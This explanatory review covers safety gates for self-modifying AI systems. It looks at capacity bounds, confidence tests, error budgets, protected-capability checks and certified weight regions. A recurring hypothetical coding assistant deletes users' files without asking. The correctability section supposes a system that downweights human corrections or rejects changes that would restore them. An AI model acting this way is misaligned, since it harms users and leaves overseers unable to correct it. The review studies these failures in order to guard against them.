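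The gate can accept at most (R₀ − R*)/τ changes, where R₀ is the starting risk and R* is the lowest risk in the collection, because each change lowers the true risk by at least τ. If risk can fall from 0.30 to 0.10 and τ is 0.01, the limit is 20. The first condition tightens this limit, because the measured error must drop by 2ε + τ each time and its total drop cannot exceed R₀ − R* + 2ε. With a capacity of 10, the gate can accept at most three changes using 10,000 validation cases, or twelve using a million.

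A gate this strict rejects many good changes. The coding assistant's revised instructions raised its success rate by 3.9 percentage points on 1,000 tasks. Even if the assistant's capacity were only 10, the gate would need about 62,000 tasks to accept that gain with τ at 0.01. But the gate does not block improvement permanently. Wang and colleagues suggest letting the cap grow with the square root of the number of training cases. The cap might be 100 at 10,000 cases and 1,000 at a million, while the training error term falls from about 0.10 to about 0.03 by the same rough formula. In their view, the danger comes from a system whose capacity grows too large for its data. Under a rising cap, however, the developers have a separate guarantee for each sample size instead of one that holds for all time.

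### Small experiments

An earlier version of the paper reported two experiments that the published version leaves out. In one, a simulated learner raised the degree of a polynomial step by step, up to 30. It had 150 training cases and 60 validation cases, and the researchers flipped 35% of the labels at random. Accepting any increase in capacity that did not worsen the training error led to a final test error of 0.409, compared with 0.350 for the two-condition gate.

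The difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but the settings make the experiment a weak test of the capacity cap. The cap was 31, the capacity of polynomials of degree 30 in one variable, so with a single input variable it would have excluded nothing, and only the validation condition could have rejected changes. The researchers also scaled the error term by 0.10. Without that scaling, ε would have been about 0.75 with only 60 validation cases, and no change could have passed. The experiment was run five times.

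The other experiment kept the family of predictors fixed and varied the length of training. One learner stopped when its step sizes had added up to 2.5, and the other continued for 50,000 steps. The longer run produced a larger and lasting gap between test error and training error. There is a theoretical reason to cap the sum of the step sizes, M. For smooth losses, the expected gap is at most a constant times M·e^(βM)/m, where β measures how quickly the slope of the loss can change. The proof requires a step-size schedule that would stay the same if one training case were replaced, so it does not cover a system that chooses its step sizes based on how its own training is going, as a self-modifying learner would be expected to do.

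### From learning to correction

The same three researchers apply this theory to safety in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They argue that tests of behaviour certify only the current version of a system, while long-run safety depends on the learner that will produce later versions. They call a system "teachable" if it can still take in corrections, revised constraints and new goals after any series of changes that its gate permits. On this view, a change is unsafe if it makes later correction ineffective, even when the system behaves just as well as before.

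This worry differs from the one about realistic agents that resist a new goal because it would lower their present utility. A system can become hard to correct without any tendency to resist, and the position paper gives three ways this could happen.

- The system drops a distinction that its tasks do not reward. If it no longer represents the difference between having a user's consent and lacking it, corrections about consent look like unrelated exceptions.
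- The system changes how strongly different kinds of feedback affect it. A learner might receive both task rewards and human corrections, and repeatedly reduce the weight on corrections until they hardly move it. It would go on improving at its tasks all the while.
- The system's rule for approving changes comes to treat any gain in correctability as a cost, and refuses the changes that would restore it.

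A system's capacity matters because people can supply only a limited number of corrections, and a system with very large capacity can fit each one as a special case. Suppose users object after the coding assistant deletes three files without telling them. The correction has worked if the assistant learns to ask before deleting any file. But it could fit the same data equally well by learning to ask only about those three files, and it would then delete a fourth without asking.

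The position paper therefore adds to the cap a rule that a gate should refuse any change that pushes the system's response to correction below some threshold. The original guarantee needed this addition because it compares a system only with the best predictor in its own family. A system that had reduced itself to one unchangeable answer would meet that standard perfectly. The validation condition would block such a collapse if it caused errors in the validation cases, but not if the system had lost only distinctions that those cases never required.

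A developer could test a new version against the floor by giving it and the old version the same corrections and the same limited budget for learning from them. In a hypothetical trial, 50 examples might teach the coding assistant to leave archived files alone. If the old version then did so in 95 of 100 fresh cases and the new one in only 60, the gate would reject the new version even though it completes 39 more tasks. The researchers also propose a "plasticity reserve", a part of the model that ordinary optimization cannot change and that stays available for corrections. They concede that it would reduce performance somewhat.

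Their own evidence that a system loses correctability is slight. They trained two copies of a small classifier, stopping one when its total step size reached a cap and letting the other train to more than twice that total, and then gave both the same corrective training.

| Measure | Stopped at the cap | Trained past the cap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on familiar cases | 0.917 ± 0.004 | 0.915 ± 0.005 |
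| Accuracy on shifted cases | 0.369 ± 0.058 | 0.370 ± 0.053 |
| Test loss minus training loss | 0.030 ± 0.034 | 0.058 ± 0.037 |
| Gain on held-out corrections | 0.0050 ± 0.0039 | 0.0044 ± 0.0033 |

The copy that trained longer gained about 12% less from the correction, but this difference is much smaller than the spread in either copy's results. The researchers describe the study as a toy illustration. Earlier work on loss of plasticity gives them firmer support. It found that deep networks can lose the ability to learn from new experience over long training. But those networks did not modify themselves, so the work does not show whether a self-modifying system would cause this loss in itself.

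### Where the guarantee runs out

The theorem assumes that all cases are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. A deployed agent seldom meets that condition, because its actions affect which tasks come next and users bring it different work as it improves. The position paper argues for correctability on the basis of this kind of change, since new tools, laws and adversaries keep appearing and people must be able to revise what the system does in response. The theorem supports that argument more as an analogy than as a proof, because its guarantee lapses in the situations where correction matters most.

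Taken literally, the requirement of finite capacity also rules out very few systems. A computer with B bits of memory can hold at most 2^B different programs, and a family of that size has a VC dimension of at most B. Every system therefore meets the theorem's condition unless it can keep acquiring memory. It is more useful to ask whether a system's capacity is small compared with its data, which depends on the numbers in the gate.

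Current systems would need very large validation sets to get a meaningful guarantee. The bound that Wang and colleagues use for a common type of neural network grows with W log W, where W is the number of weights. For the model with 27 billion weights that edited itself, this comes to hundreds of billions, and a meaningful guarantee would need more validation cases than that, whereas Fan and colleagues had 490. Leaving the weights unchanged lowers the requirement, but it remains high. If the coding assistant may rewrite only 2,000 characters of instructions, and each character has 256 possible values, its reachable family can have a capacity of up to 16,000. With 10,000 validation tasks, ε would exceed 1, so the result would guarantee nothing. Reducing ε to 0.05 would take about 6.4 million tasks.

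Large networks often do well on new cases, and these bounds cannot explain why. Training seems to favour solutions that generalize, even though many others would fit the data equally well. In the earlier version of their paper, Wang and colleagues accepted that a single oversized model may generalize, but argued that a system which enlarges itself through hundreds of changes accumulates a risk that this tendency cannot offset. Their evidence was the polynomial experiment, which did not use a large network. A more convincing reply is the narrower one that the theorem concerns guarantees that hold for every distribution. A system beyond the boundary has lost that guarantee, but it may still be able to learn from the data it will actually meet. Developers who let it continue are relying on experience with similar systems.

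The earlier version recommends tracking a stand-in for capacity, such as the number of weights, the size of a retrieval library or the number of tools. These are easy to count, but the number of tools is a poor measure of capacity because one tool can contain a table of a million memorized answers. The researchers also recommend a single cap for the whole system, because a small change in architecture can multiply the effect of a change in representation. They do not say how to compute such a cap for a model combined with its tools.

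Another objection is that a system can learn well and still do harm. The gate limits average loss, so its result depends on how someone defines the goal, as a proof's does. If every failed task counts the same, the gate would accept the coding assistant's new instructions, given enough data. If a deletion counts as 1 and an ordinary failure as 0.05, the average loss rises from 0.0150 to 0.0159, and the gate would reject the instructions. The theory works equally well with either loss and gives no reason to prefer one.

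Correctability does not guarantee safety either. The researchers say a safe system must also behave acceptably now, and correcting an assistant after it has deleted a file will not restore the file. A system that stays easy to teach can also easily be taught bad behavior. The test with 50 examples would give the same result if the examples taught the assistant to stop asking before it deletes files, so the gate still needs a way to decide whose corrections should count.

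## The view that a change must pass tests against the current system

Nobody can yet prove much about a large network, and the capacity bounds require more validation cases than developers have. A common and much simpler test is to run the new version and the current one on the same tasks and keep whichever scores higher. Some researchers think this comparison can serve as a boundary between adaptive and unsafe learning if it allows for luck. They think a system should change only when data show, with a stated level of confidence, that the new version is better than the current one, or at least no worse.

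The idea comes from reinforcement learning, where researchers call it safe policy improvement. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), by Philip Thomas, Georgios Theocharous and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh, uses a confidence bound to test whether a new policy meets a performance requirement, which can be the current policy's performance. Suppose the current policy succeeds on 70% of tasks and the new one succeeds on 74% of a sample. If the sample is small, the data may rule out only success rates below 68% for the new policy, so the current policy stays. A larger sample might rule out all rates below 72%, and then the new policy replaces the current one. Whenever the evidence is inconclusive, the current system stays, which is reasonable if people know its faults but have not yet discovered those of its replacement.

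### Repairs and breakages

Cai and colleagues work out what such a test should require of an agent that rewrites its own harness. The paper's condition uses three quantities. Z is the current agent's failure rate. L is the gain on failed tasks, expressed as a share of all tasks. D is the average size of the change on retained tasks, whether up or down. Whatever the direction of the changes on retained tasks,

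overall gain ≥ L − (1 − Z) × D

If developers require L to be at least λ and D to be at most δ, every change that meets both requirements is an improvement as long as

λ > (1 − Z)δ

For the coding assistant, Z is 0.30, L is 0.06 (60 repairs in 1,000 tasks) and D is 0.03 (21 breakages in 700 retained tasks). L, the gain on failures, must exceed 0.70 × 0.03 = 0.021, so the change meets the condition with a net gain of 3.9 percentage points. However, in three tasks the assistant no longer asks before it deletes files.

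This calculation treats the trial's proportions as exact. A gate has only estimates, so the paper's validation rule adds error terms. It accepts a candidate if the estimated gain on failed tasks is at least a threshold τ, the estimated change on retained tasks is at most δ, and

Δ = τ − ε_L − (1 − Ẑ + ε_Z)(δ + ε_D) > 0

Here Ẑ is the estimated failure rate, and ε_L, ε_D and ε_Z are the largest plausible errors in the estimates of L, D and Z. Δ is a gain developers can count on. If the errors are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.005, and the thresholds equal the assistant's own figures, Δ is 0.06 − 0.01 − 0.705 × 0.05, or about 0.015. The gate therefore accepts the change but guarantees only 1.5 of the 3.9 points.

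Estimating the failure rate to within 0.005 with 99% confidence takes about 106,000 independent tasks, by the bound that Cai and colleagues use. With 1,000 tasks the margin is about 0.05, so the rule would reject the assistant's new instructions. The tasks also have to be new, whereas the assistant's trial used tasks whose failures had prompted the revision. Wei and colleagues add that keeping a test set secret is not enough if its results influence later proposals.

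If the gate has at most a 1% chance of error in each of five rounds, there is at least a 95% chance that the total improvement is at least the sum of the Δs for the accepted changes. Five accepted changes with a Δ of 0.015 each would put that sum at 7.5 points. The theorem allows each round to depend on earlier ones, but it assumes that the scoring and the mix of tasks stay the same. Developers must also collect new reference data after each accepted change, because the old data record where the previous version failed and were already used in choosing its successor.

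An experiment on DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems, shows that this caution can exclude many good changes. Three methods each generated 96 candidate changes, and the gate accepted two of the 288. When the researchers later tested the candidates on separate tasks, between 26% and 39% of each method's candidates appeared to meet the target. One rejected candidate had a measured gain of 14.6 points from failed tasks, but with only 48 validation tasks, the lower bound on its gain was 3.8 points, below the target of 5. Further runs supported an overall gain of at least 5.6 points on the separate tasks.

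### A ceiling on validated improvement

The rule also stops working when a system is already good. It treats the full permitted change on retained tasks as a loss, even if the candidate has broken nothing, and the gain on failed tasks must be large enough to cover it. Cai and colleagues show that the rule can validate an improvement only if the current system's expected score is below

1 − (1 − Z)δ − measurement error

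At a failure rate of 0.05, a δ of 0.05 and a total error of 0.02, this ceiling is 1 − 0.0475 − 0.02, or about 0.93. A system that scores 0.95 is already above it and can gain at most 0.05. The rule requires a gain of more than 0.0675, so it would reject even a candidate that fixed every failure and broke nothing.

A smaller δ raises the ceiling, to about 0.97 at δ = 0.01. But measured changes on retained tasks include noise from the agent's variability. If an agent succeeds on a task half the time, two runs of the unchanged agent will disagree half the time, and each disagreement will count as a change. Repeating every task reduces this effect slowly. With m runs per task, noise can inflate the measured change by up to 1/√(2m), and reducing that limit to 0.01 takes 5,000 runs of every task.

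The paper's alternative rule subtracts the candidate's own measured losses instead of the largest permitted change, and it does not count improvements on retained tasks. For the system at 0.95, a candidate that repairs half the remaining failures and breaks nothing has a gain of 0.025. If the error terms total 0.02, the alternative rule accepts it with a guaranteed gain of 0.005. The ceiling therefore came partly from how the first rule counted losses.

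Improvements still take more testing to confirm as a system nears its maximum performance, because the remaining gains are small and require finer measurements. The testing plan that Cai and colleagues analyse needs roughly 25 times as many tasks, and 25 times as many runs of each, when the remaining gap is one-fifth the size. They also prove that, in the worst case, the amount of testing required grows under any procedure.

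### An error budget in place of a proof

A gate that tests many candidates will eventually accept one that passes by luck unless it becomes stricter. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) address this by giving the whole series of tests a single error budget. Their system, SGM, keeps the Gödel machine's requirement that every change be justified but accepts statistical evidence instead of a proof. It has to show only that the candidate scores higher than the current version on a stated measure, which is easier than showing, as the original machine had to, that switching is better than continuing to search.

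With a budget of 5%, the k-th test can receive a share of 5%/(k(k + 1)). The first test gets 2.5%, the second about 0.83% and the tenth about 0.05%. Each test uses up its share, even if the change fails. The shares never add up to more than 5%, so the chance of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement is at most 5%, however many tests are run.

One of SGM's tests works like a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1 and draws fresh tasks. With a betting fraction of 0.5, the stake grows by half whenever only the candidate succeeds, shrinks by half whenever only the current version succeeds, and otherwise stays the same. If the candidate is no better, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40, or 2.5%. The first test therefore accepts a candidate once the stake reaches 40. If the coding assistant's 1,000 tasks had been fresh,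 its 60 repairs and 21 breakages would have raised the stake from 1 to about 17,500.

The same evidence fails a cruder test that Wei and colleagues describe, which allows for every task changing from failure to success or back. For five rounds with one candidate each, 1,000 fresh tasks per round and a total error of 5%, that test requires a measured gain of 9.6 points. The betting test needs a smaller gain because 919 of the assistant's tasks came out the same under both versions. But the betting test establishes only that there is some gain, whereas Cai and colleagues' rule also guarantees its size.

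Wu and colleagues first tried SGM on a small numerical problem, choosing settings for a program that computes integrals. They ran 2,000 series of 40 proposals each. A gate that looked at only eight tasks per candidate accepted at least one change that was not an improvement in 76.5% of the series. SGM never accepted such a change, and its final success rate was 77.66%, compared with 75.82% for the eight-task gate, but it used about nine times as many evaluations. However, a gate that tested each candidate at the 5% level, with no shared budget, also never accepted such a change, and it used slightly fewer evaluations than SGM and reached a slightly higher final success rate.

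In artificial simulations, the shared budget did reduce the share of series with a mistaken acceptance, from 3.35–3.95% to 0.15–0.20%. Nearly all the mistaken acceptances it prevented were of changes with no effect, and the systems ended with lower scores because the gate also refused more real improvements. A candidate with a true gain of 10 points had a 28.7% chance of passing a test at the 5% level, but only a 4.6% chance at the level allotted to the tenth test.

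One short run also tested SGM on a real image classifier. SGM accepted a first candidate that was right on 3,941 test draws where its predecessor was wrong, and wrong on 954 where its predecessor was right. It rejected a second candidate, which had scored 0.43 points better during development but for which the counts were 401 and 405. The run shows that the procedure can be carried out, but two decisions are too few to give a good estimate of its error rate over a long series.

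*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) compares several gates on language-model agents that revised their own harnesses. The experiments paired three benchmarks with two models, and each of the six combinations had five runs of 30 rounds. The paper's own gate, TRUST, limits the expected share of accepted changes that do serious harm, rather than the chance of accepting any such change. The greedy gate in the table accepts any candidate with a higher validation score, and PACE tests each candidate separately without a budget for the series. The table's figures are averages over the six combinations.

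| Gate | Accepted changes that were not improvements | Improving candidates accepted | Final gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy | 45.6% | 50.6% | 23.6 |
| PACE | 1.1% | 8.4% | 22.4 |
| SGM, Hoeffding test | 0% | 0.6% | 2.8 |
| SGM, Bernstein test | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| TRUST | 2.8% | 14.3% | 24.8 |

The two versions of SGM accepted a total of three changes across all runs. They used general-purpose bounds instead of the betting test and had only 200 validation examples. If a 5% error budget were spread evenly over 30 rounds, a Hoeffding test on all 200 examples would require a measured gain of about 25 points. With so few examples, strict error control rejects nearly every change.

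The greedy gate finished only 1.2 points behind TRUST, even though almost half of the changes it accepted were not improvements, because it also accepted far more good changes. Its scores were less steady. Its worst fall during a run averaged about 5 points, compared with 0.05 for TRUST. Someone who cares only about the final average might reasonably choose the greedy gate. The case for a stricter gate depends on how much harm a bad change can do while it is in place.

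### Behaviour that an average misses

Like the gate with a capacity cap, each of these gates uses an average, so with enough data it would accept the coding assistant's new instructions. A scorer that checked only whether the assistant finished the job could make the result even worse, because it would count the three unannounced deletions as successes and raise the net gain from 3.9 to 4.2 points.

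Cai and colleagues show that a limit on the average change gives little protection to a small group of tasks. If the average change on retained tasks is at most δ, the average change in a group that makes up a share w of them can still be as large as δ/w. Suppose that 10 of the 700 retained tasks involve deleting files. With δ at 0.03, the limit for those ten tasks is 2.1, which rules nothing out because no score can fall by more than 1. The assistant could stop asking in all ten tasks and the gate might still accept the change.

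One remedy is to limit the average change among the worst-affected tasks, for example the worst 10 of the 700. This protects every group of at least that size without anyone having to specify the group. But if the limit stays at 0.03, a single fully broken task would be enough to reject the change, whether the assistant had deleted a file or misspelled a heading. Estimating the average for the worst-affected tasks can also take about 70 times as much data as estimating the ordinary average, because it depends on so few of the tasks.

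The other remedy is for people to name the behaviour and test it separately. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes a gate that does this. Before testing begins, developers choose at least one main objective and a list of protected capabilities. The candidate must beat the current version on a main objective by a meaningful margin. It must also pass a non-inferiority test on every protected capability, whatever its gains elsewhere. Passing this test requires data that rule out a loss larger than a stated tolerance.

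For the coding assistant, asking before deletion would be a protected capability with its own set of test tasks. If the new instructions lowered the rate of asking from 10 in 10 to 7 in 10, the assistant would lose 30 points on this measure but only 0.3 points on the overall average. A gate with a tolerance of 2 points would reject the change, however many programs the assistant repaired. Lonkar also requires candidates to pass fixed checks, such as limits on which tools they may use, and then a trial with restricted use before they replace the current version.

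Even a large number of scores can be misleading, because the evaluator may overrate a candidate's style of answer. To correct for this, Lonkar's gate scores a separate sample with both the usual evaluator and a more trusted procedure, such as human judges following fixed rules. It then subtracts a cautious estimate of the overrating from the candidate's measured gain.

Lonkar tested this correction in a simulation of 3,000 series with ten candidates each. About half the candidates were harmful, with a true effect of −10 points, and the rest had a true effect of +25 points. When the evaluator overrated candidates by 25 points, a gate without the correction accepted at least one harmful candidate in 2,997 of the 3,000 series, while the corrected gate accepted none. With 5,000 observations in each sample, the corrected gate accepted between 53% and 76% of the good candidates, depending on the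 evaluator's bias. With 20,000, it accepted all of them.

The correction depends on how accurately the calibration sample reflects the evaluator's bias. In another simulation the true bias was 25 points but the sample showed only 5, and the corrected gate accepted a harmful candidate in every series. The simulations also didn't show whether the non-inferiority test can catch a loss in the protected capability, which is the most relevant part of the design, because every candidate had a true effect of zero on that capability. Lonkar says that no real agent took part.

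This kind of protection requires a lot of data. In Lonkar's planning example, which has three tests and a margin of 10 points, each test takes about 85,000 observations for the first candidate and 232,000 for the hundredth. It also covers only the behaviours that somebody thought to list. A developer who never imagined that a line about coding style might stop the assistant from asking would have had no reason to protect that behaviour.

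### The cost of testing for rare failures

Even when a behaviour is on the list, tests can miss a failure that is rare. If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n trials without a failure, people can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Lonkar's simulation, for example, had no harmful acceptance in 3,000 series, which puts the upper limit on the rate at about 1 in 1,000.

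Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, it takes about 47,000. A test of 1,000 trials would be nearly useless for this purpose, since a system that fails once in 10,000 trials has a 90% chance of completing the test without a failure.

The failure must also be possible in each trial. If 1 in 100 of the coding assistant's tasks involves deleting a file, it takes about 3 million ordinary tasks to get 30,000 deletion tasks. Developers can write deletion tasks themselves, but the failure rate on those tasks may differ from the rate on users' tasks. The result also applies to only one version, so the next candidate needs another 30,000 trials unless the developers have some other reason to think that the change does not affect deletion.

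Average scores are even less suited to ruling out rare failures. Wu and colleagues say that their guarantee does not limit catastrophic losses, and Lonkar recommends separate hard limits for rare disasters. Whether a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is good enough depends on how much the system is used and how much harm a failure does. At that rate, an assistant that handles a million deletion requests a year would make about 100 unannounced deletions.

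### Drift through comparison with predecessors

Tests can also miss drift. If a gate allows a loss of 0.2 percentage points from one version to the next, 50 accepted changes can add up to a loss of 10 points. Wu and colleagues trace this concern to a 2021 study of updates to medical software by Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon, who call the process "bio-creep".

A gate that requires a real improvement from every change keeps the overall average from drifting down, but it doesn't protect particular behaviours, such as asking before deleting. If the gate tolerates losses on the average, the average can drift down too. In its main experiments, TRUST allowed a loss of up to 10 points per change. Over 30 rounds, that tolerance could in theory permit a loss of any size, although the measured losses were tiny.

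The remedy is to compare each candidate with a fixed original as well. Lonkar's gate does this for protected capabilities. If all 50 changes must stay within 0.2 points of the same original, the total loss cannot exceed 0.2 points as long as the tests are accurate. Developers may later want to replace the original with a newer version, and Lonkar requires a separate test of the new reference against the old one. Losses can add up across these replacements, but there are fewer replacements than changes. With four replacements over the 50 changes and a tolerance of 0.2 points each time, the total loss is at most 1 point, with up to 0.8 from the replacements and 0.2 from changes since the last one.

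A candidate still needs to be compared with its predecessor. If the original assistant succeeds on 70% of tasks and the current one on 89.5%, a candidate that succeeds on 75% would pass if compared only with the original, but most of the improvement would be lost.

Small tolerances are also hard to enforce. Under the general bound that Lonkar uses, a single test at 95% confidence needs about 1.5 million tasks to confirm that an unchanged capability has lost no more than 0.2 points. Tests that take advantage of how rarely two versions' results differ can use fewer tasks, but developers with a few thousand tasks will have to tolerate larger losses or refuse most changes.

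A fixed original also becomes less useful as the work changes. Lonkar's bound on the total loss assumes that the measure and the mix of tasks stay the same. If users start asking the coding assistant to manage databases, which the original could hardly do, almost any candidate will match the original on those tasks. Comparing candidates with the original then does not protect the assistant's new skills, and developers have to decide when a later version is good enough to become the standard.

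## The view that changes must stay inside a region certified in advance

Tests of this kind must be repeated for every proposed change. Some researchers would rather do most of the checking once, beforehand. They would take an already verified version of the system, work out how far its weights can move without breaking a stated requirement, and accept any change within that distance. Every version inside this certified region meets the requirement, including versions that nobody has run.

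Scrivens makes the boldest case for this approach in two preprints from March 2026. In the first, which also supplied the definitions of a gate's two error rates, Scrivens argues that a gate that classifies changes as safe or unsafe must eventually fail. *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) tests that claim on simulated robots and a language model. Both are single-author papers, and neither appears to have been peer-reviewed.

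### Why a classifier runs out of safe changes

The argument starts from Scrivens's two demands on a gate, a finite sum of false acceptance rates and an infinite sum of true positive rates:

Σ δₙ < ∞  and  Σ TPRₙ = ∞

To meet the first demand, δₙ has to fall quickly. If it is 0.01/n² at step n, the rates add up to about 0.016. If the gate's errors are also independent, the gate has about a 98% chance of never accepting an unsafe change, even if one is proposed at every step. Rates of 0.01/n fall too slowly. Their sum is infinite, so under the same conditions the gate would eventually accept an unsafe change.

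The two rates depend on each other because safe and unsafe changes can look alike. A classifier sees some evidence x about a change, such as the averages of the new weights. Let P⁺ be the distribution of that evidence for safe changes and P⁻ its distribution for unsafe ones. Let ℓ(x) be how many times more likely x is under P⁺ than under P⁻. If the gate accepts whenever x falls in some set A, then

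TPR = ∫_A ℓ dP⁻  and  δ = ∫_A 1 dP⁻

Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on the integral of a product, then gives for any α above 1

TPR ≤ (∫ ℓ^α dP⁻)^(1/α) × δ^(1 − 1/α) = C·δ^β

Here β is 1 − 1/α, and C is the first factor computed over all possible evidence. C can be finite only if the two distributions overlap, in the sense that an unsafe change can produce any evidence that a safe change can.

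Suppose that δₙ = c/n^p, with p above 1. The bound becomes a constant divided by n^(pβ), and its sum over n is finite whenever pβ is above 1. A large enough α achieves that, as long as C stays finite. For example, if the evidence forms two bell curves one standard deviation apart, α = 3 gives β = 2/3 and C ≈ 2.72. With δₙ = 0.01/n², the true positive rate is at most 0.126/n^(4/3). These upper bounds add up to about 0.45, so the gate would accept fewer than one safe change on average, even if one arrived at every step forever.

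The argument has an exception. The rates 1/(n ln² n) also have a finite sum, but they fall so slowly that the sum becomes infinite if each rate is raised to a power below 1. Scrivens accepts that the best possible classifier may then meet both demands, and treats such schedules as edge cases. But developers choose the schedule, so they could choose this one.

Scrivens's answer is that progress would still be very slow. Over N steps with a total risk budget of B, the number of safe changes that the best classifier can accept, if one arrives at every step, is

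N × Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + Δ)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Δ is the separation between the two curves in standard deviations. With a million steps, a budget of 1 and a separation of 1, each step can have a false acceptance rate of one in a million, which corresponds to z = −4.75. Adding the separation gives −3.75. About 0.000087 of the curve lies below that point, so the gate can accept about 87 safe changes in a million steps. Over 10,000 steps, it can accept about 33. A certified region that admitted half of all safe changes would accept 500,000 in a million steps.

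The ceiling is very sensitive to the separation, however. At a separation of 5, the same formula allows about 597,000.

### Eighteen classifiers and a small controller

The main experiment used a network of 240 parameters to steer a simulated robot past three round obstacles. A controller counted as safe if the robot's centre never entered an obstacle. Each proposed change added random noise to every parameter, and about 19% of such changes to a safe controller left it safe.

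Scrivens tried 18 classifier set-ups as gates. Three were designed for this task, which ran for 500 steps. A small neural network trained once on 200 examples accepted 37% of unsafe changes and 42% of safe ones. Retraining it every 50 steps cut those rates to 2% and 1%, and the network rejected every change after step 42. The third design accepted 9% of unsafe changes and 5% of safe ones. The other 15 combined standard classifiers with three descriptions of the controller and did no better. One network labelled all its training examples correctly, but its false acceptance rates in the test added up to at least 52.

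The verdict that all 18 classifiers failed rests on their error rates not falling fast enough, since no finite run can show that a sum is infinite. By that standard, any classifier with a fixed error rate fails. A more informative result is that most of them accepted safe changes only slightly more often than unsafe ones, so they could tell little from their evidence. In a related comparison, two gates that could run each new controller through the full safety check accepted safe changes but no unsafe ones. Scrivens objects to the time this takes, because a full check took 410 milliseconds and a distance check takes 0.01.

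### A safe distance around a verified controller

The proposed way out begins with a controller that has passed the full check on a fixed set of journeys. Let m be the closest it comes to any obstacle on those journeys. Let L be a limit on how far its path can shift for each unit of change in its parameters, a figure that mathematicians call a Lipschitz constant. The gate accepts any version whose distance from the verified controller is less than

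r = m/L

A change smaller than r shifts the path by less than L × r = m, so the robot cannot reach an obstacle.

In the first test, m was 0.326 and L was 44.57, which gives a radius of about 0.0073. The gate accepted all 500 proposals it received, and none was unsafe. But those proposals used noise about 30 times smaller than the noise the classifiers had faced. At the classifiers' noise level, the gate would have accepted fewer than one proposal in a million.

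The second demand also depends only on how many changes are accepted, not on how much they achieve. A system could meet it by making endless changes within 0.0073 of where it began, without ever becoming much better. When Scrivens pushed a controller toward better performance inside one region with a radius of about 0.040, its score rose by 2.95% and then it had almost no room left.

To go further, the system must verify its new version, draw a new region around it and repeat. Moving through ten successive regions raised the score by 10.4%. In the run that Scrivens reports in detail, the margin m fell from 0.357 to 0.050, which left less room for each new round. On a simulated robot arm, the margin nearly doubled, and Scrivens concludes that improvement made the system safer. But that test defined safety as a minimum reward, so a controller that earned more reward was bound to look safer.

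Most of these radii use estimates of L, which Scrivens obtained by changing the parameters in various directions and adding a safety factor. A provable L is much larger, which makes the region much smaller.

| Parameters | Radius from estimated L | Provable radius |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 84 | 0.0629 | 0.0090 |
| 240 | 0.0262 | 0.0021 |
| 2,688 | 0.0346 | 0.00017 |
| 17,408 | 0.0238 | 0.00003 |

The region that allowed the 2.95% gain was therefore about 19 times as wide as the provable one for a controller of that size. Estimates can also fail, as when Scrivens added obstacles to the robot arm's workspace and one of five runs accepted 6 unsafe changes in 400 checks.

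Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, had proposed a similar method a few months earlier. Their region is a box that gives each weight its own permitted range. If training takes the model outside the box, the method moves it back to a nearby point inside. A box can leave more room for weights that matter little to the old task. The method certifies average accuracy, which the researchers estimate from a sample, so the guarantee has a small, stated chance of being wrong. They also found that the largest box was not the most useful, apparently because much of its size came from weights that hardly affected the output. Their bounds loosen as networks get deeper and wider, and the early layers of a deep network can end up almost frozen. In one image experiment, training on later tasks changed only the last layer.

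### Language models and estimated constants

Scrivens also tried the method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model with 7.6 billion parameters. Training changed only about 1.26 million numbers in small add-on matrices, and the region had a radius of 0.011. Of 200 training steps, 158 stayed inside the current region. The other 42 triggered a full check of ten hostile prompts, which the model passed each time. By the end of training, the model was 234 radii from where it had started.

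In a second run, which used 50 prompts, the check rejected 20 of the 49 versions it examined, and the final model failed. If every accepted step had either stayed inside a valid region or passed the check, the final model would have passed too, so either the estimated L was too small or the run kept a version that the check had rejected. Scrivens still maintains that the guarantee holds whatever check the developers use.

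The radius is also a problem, because Scrivens calculated it from a margin of 1.0, which seems to be the share of prompts the model handled safely. That share can jump when a tiny change in the weights alters a single word, in which case it has no finite L.

Even for a smoother measure, estimating L is risky in a large network, because L has to cover the most sensitive direction of change. In a test on GPT-2, a much smaller language model, Scrivens probed 100 random directions in a space of 147,456 dimensions and applied a safety factor of 5. If the behaviour depended on only one direction in that space, a typical random probe would register about 1/384 of the true sensitivity. Training also does not move in random directions, and there is evidence that small training changes can have wide effects. Scrivens derives a limit on L by formula, but for a model with the dimensions of Qwen-7B it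 allows only about two training steps.

### Overlap and the amount of evidence

The theorem against classifiers assumes that safe and unsafe changes overlap in everything the gate can measure. The certified region works because it contains safe changes and no unsafe ones, so that assumption is false there. Checking whether a version is within r of the original is a yes-or-no rule like any classifier's. Scrivens's own list of exceptions includes systems that restrict updates to a space somebody has verified beforehand. The two kinds of gate differ because someone has proved a fact about the region, and developers could supply the same fact to a classifier.

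The theorem cannot explain why ten of the experiment's 15 standard set-ups did badly. Those ten received all 240 parameters as evidence. A given set of parameters either passes the safety check or fails it, so safe and unsafe changes do not overlap in that evidence. A more likely reason for the poor results is that 1,000 examples were too few to learn a complicated boundary in 240 dimensions.

The bound has another assumption that matters more in practice, which is that the gate gets a fixed amount of evidence about each change. A gate can often get more by running more trials. Suppose that safe versions fail at most 10% of trials and unsafe versions at least 20%, a gap g of 0.1. The gate runs k independent trials and accepts a version if fewer than 15% fail. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value, the chance of either error is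 at most

e^(−kg²/2)

If the gate runs (4/g²) × ln(10n) trials at step n, this limit equals 0.01/n². Under the same schedule, the earlier classifier could accept fewer than one safe change over an endless series. This gate accepts nearly all of them, with an expected total of at most about 0.016 wrong rejections. It needs about 920 trials for the first change and 6,450 for the millionth.

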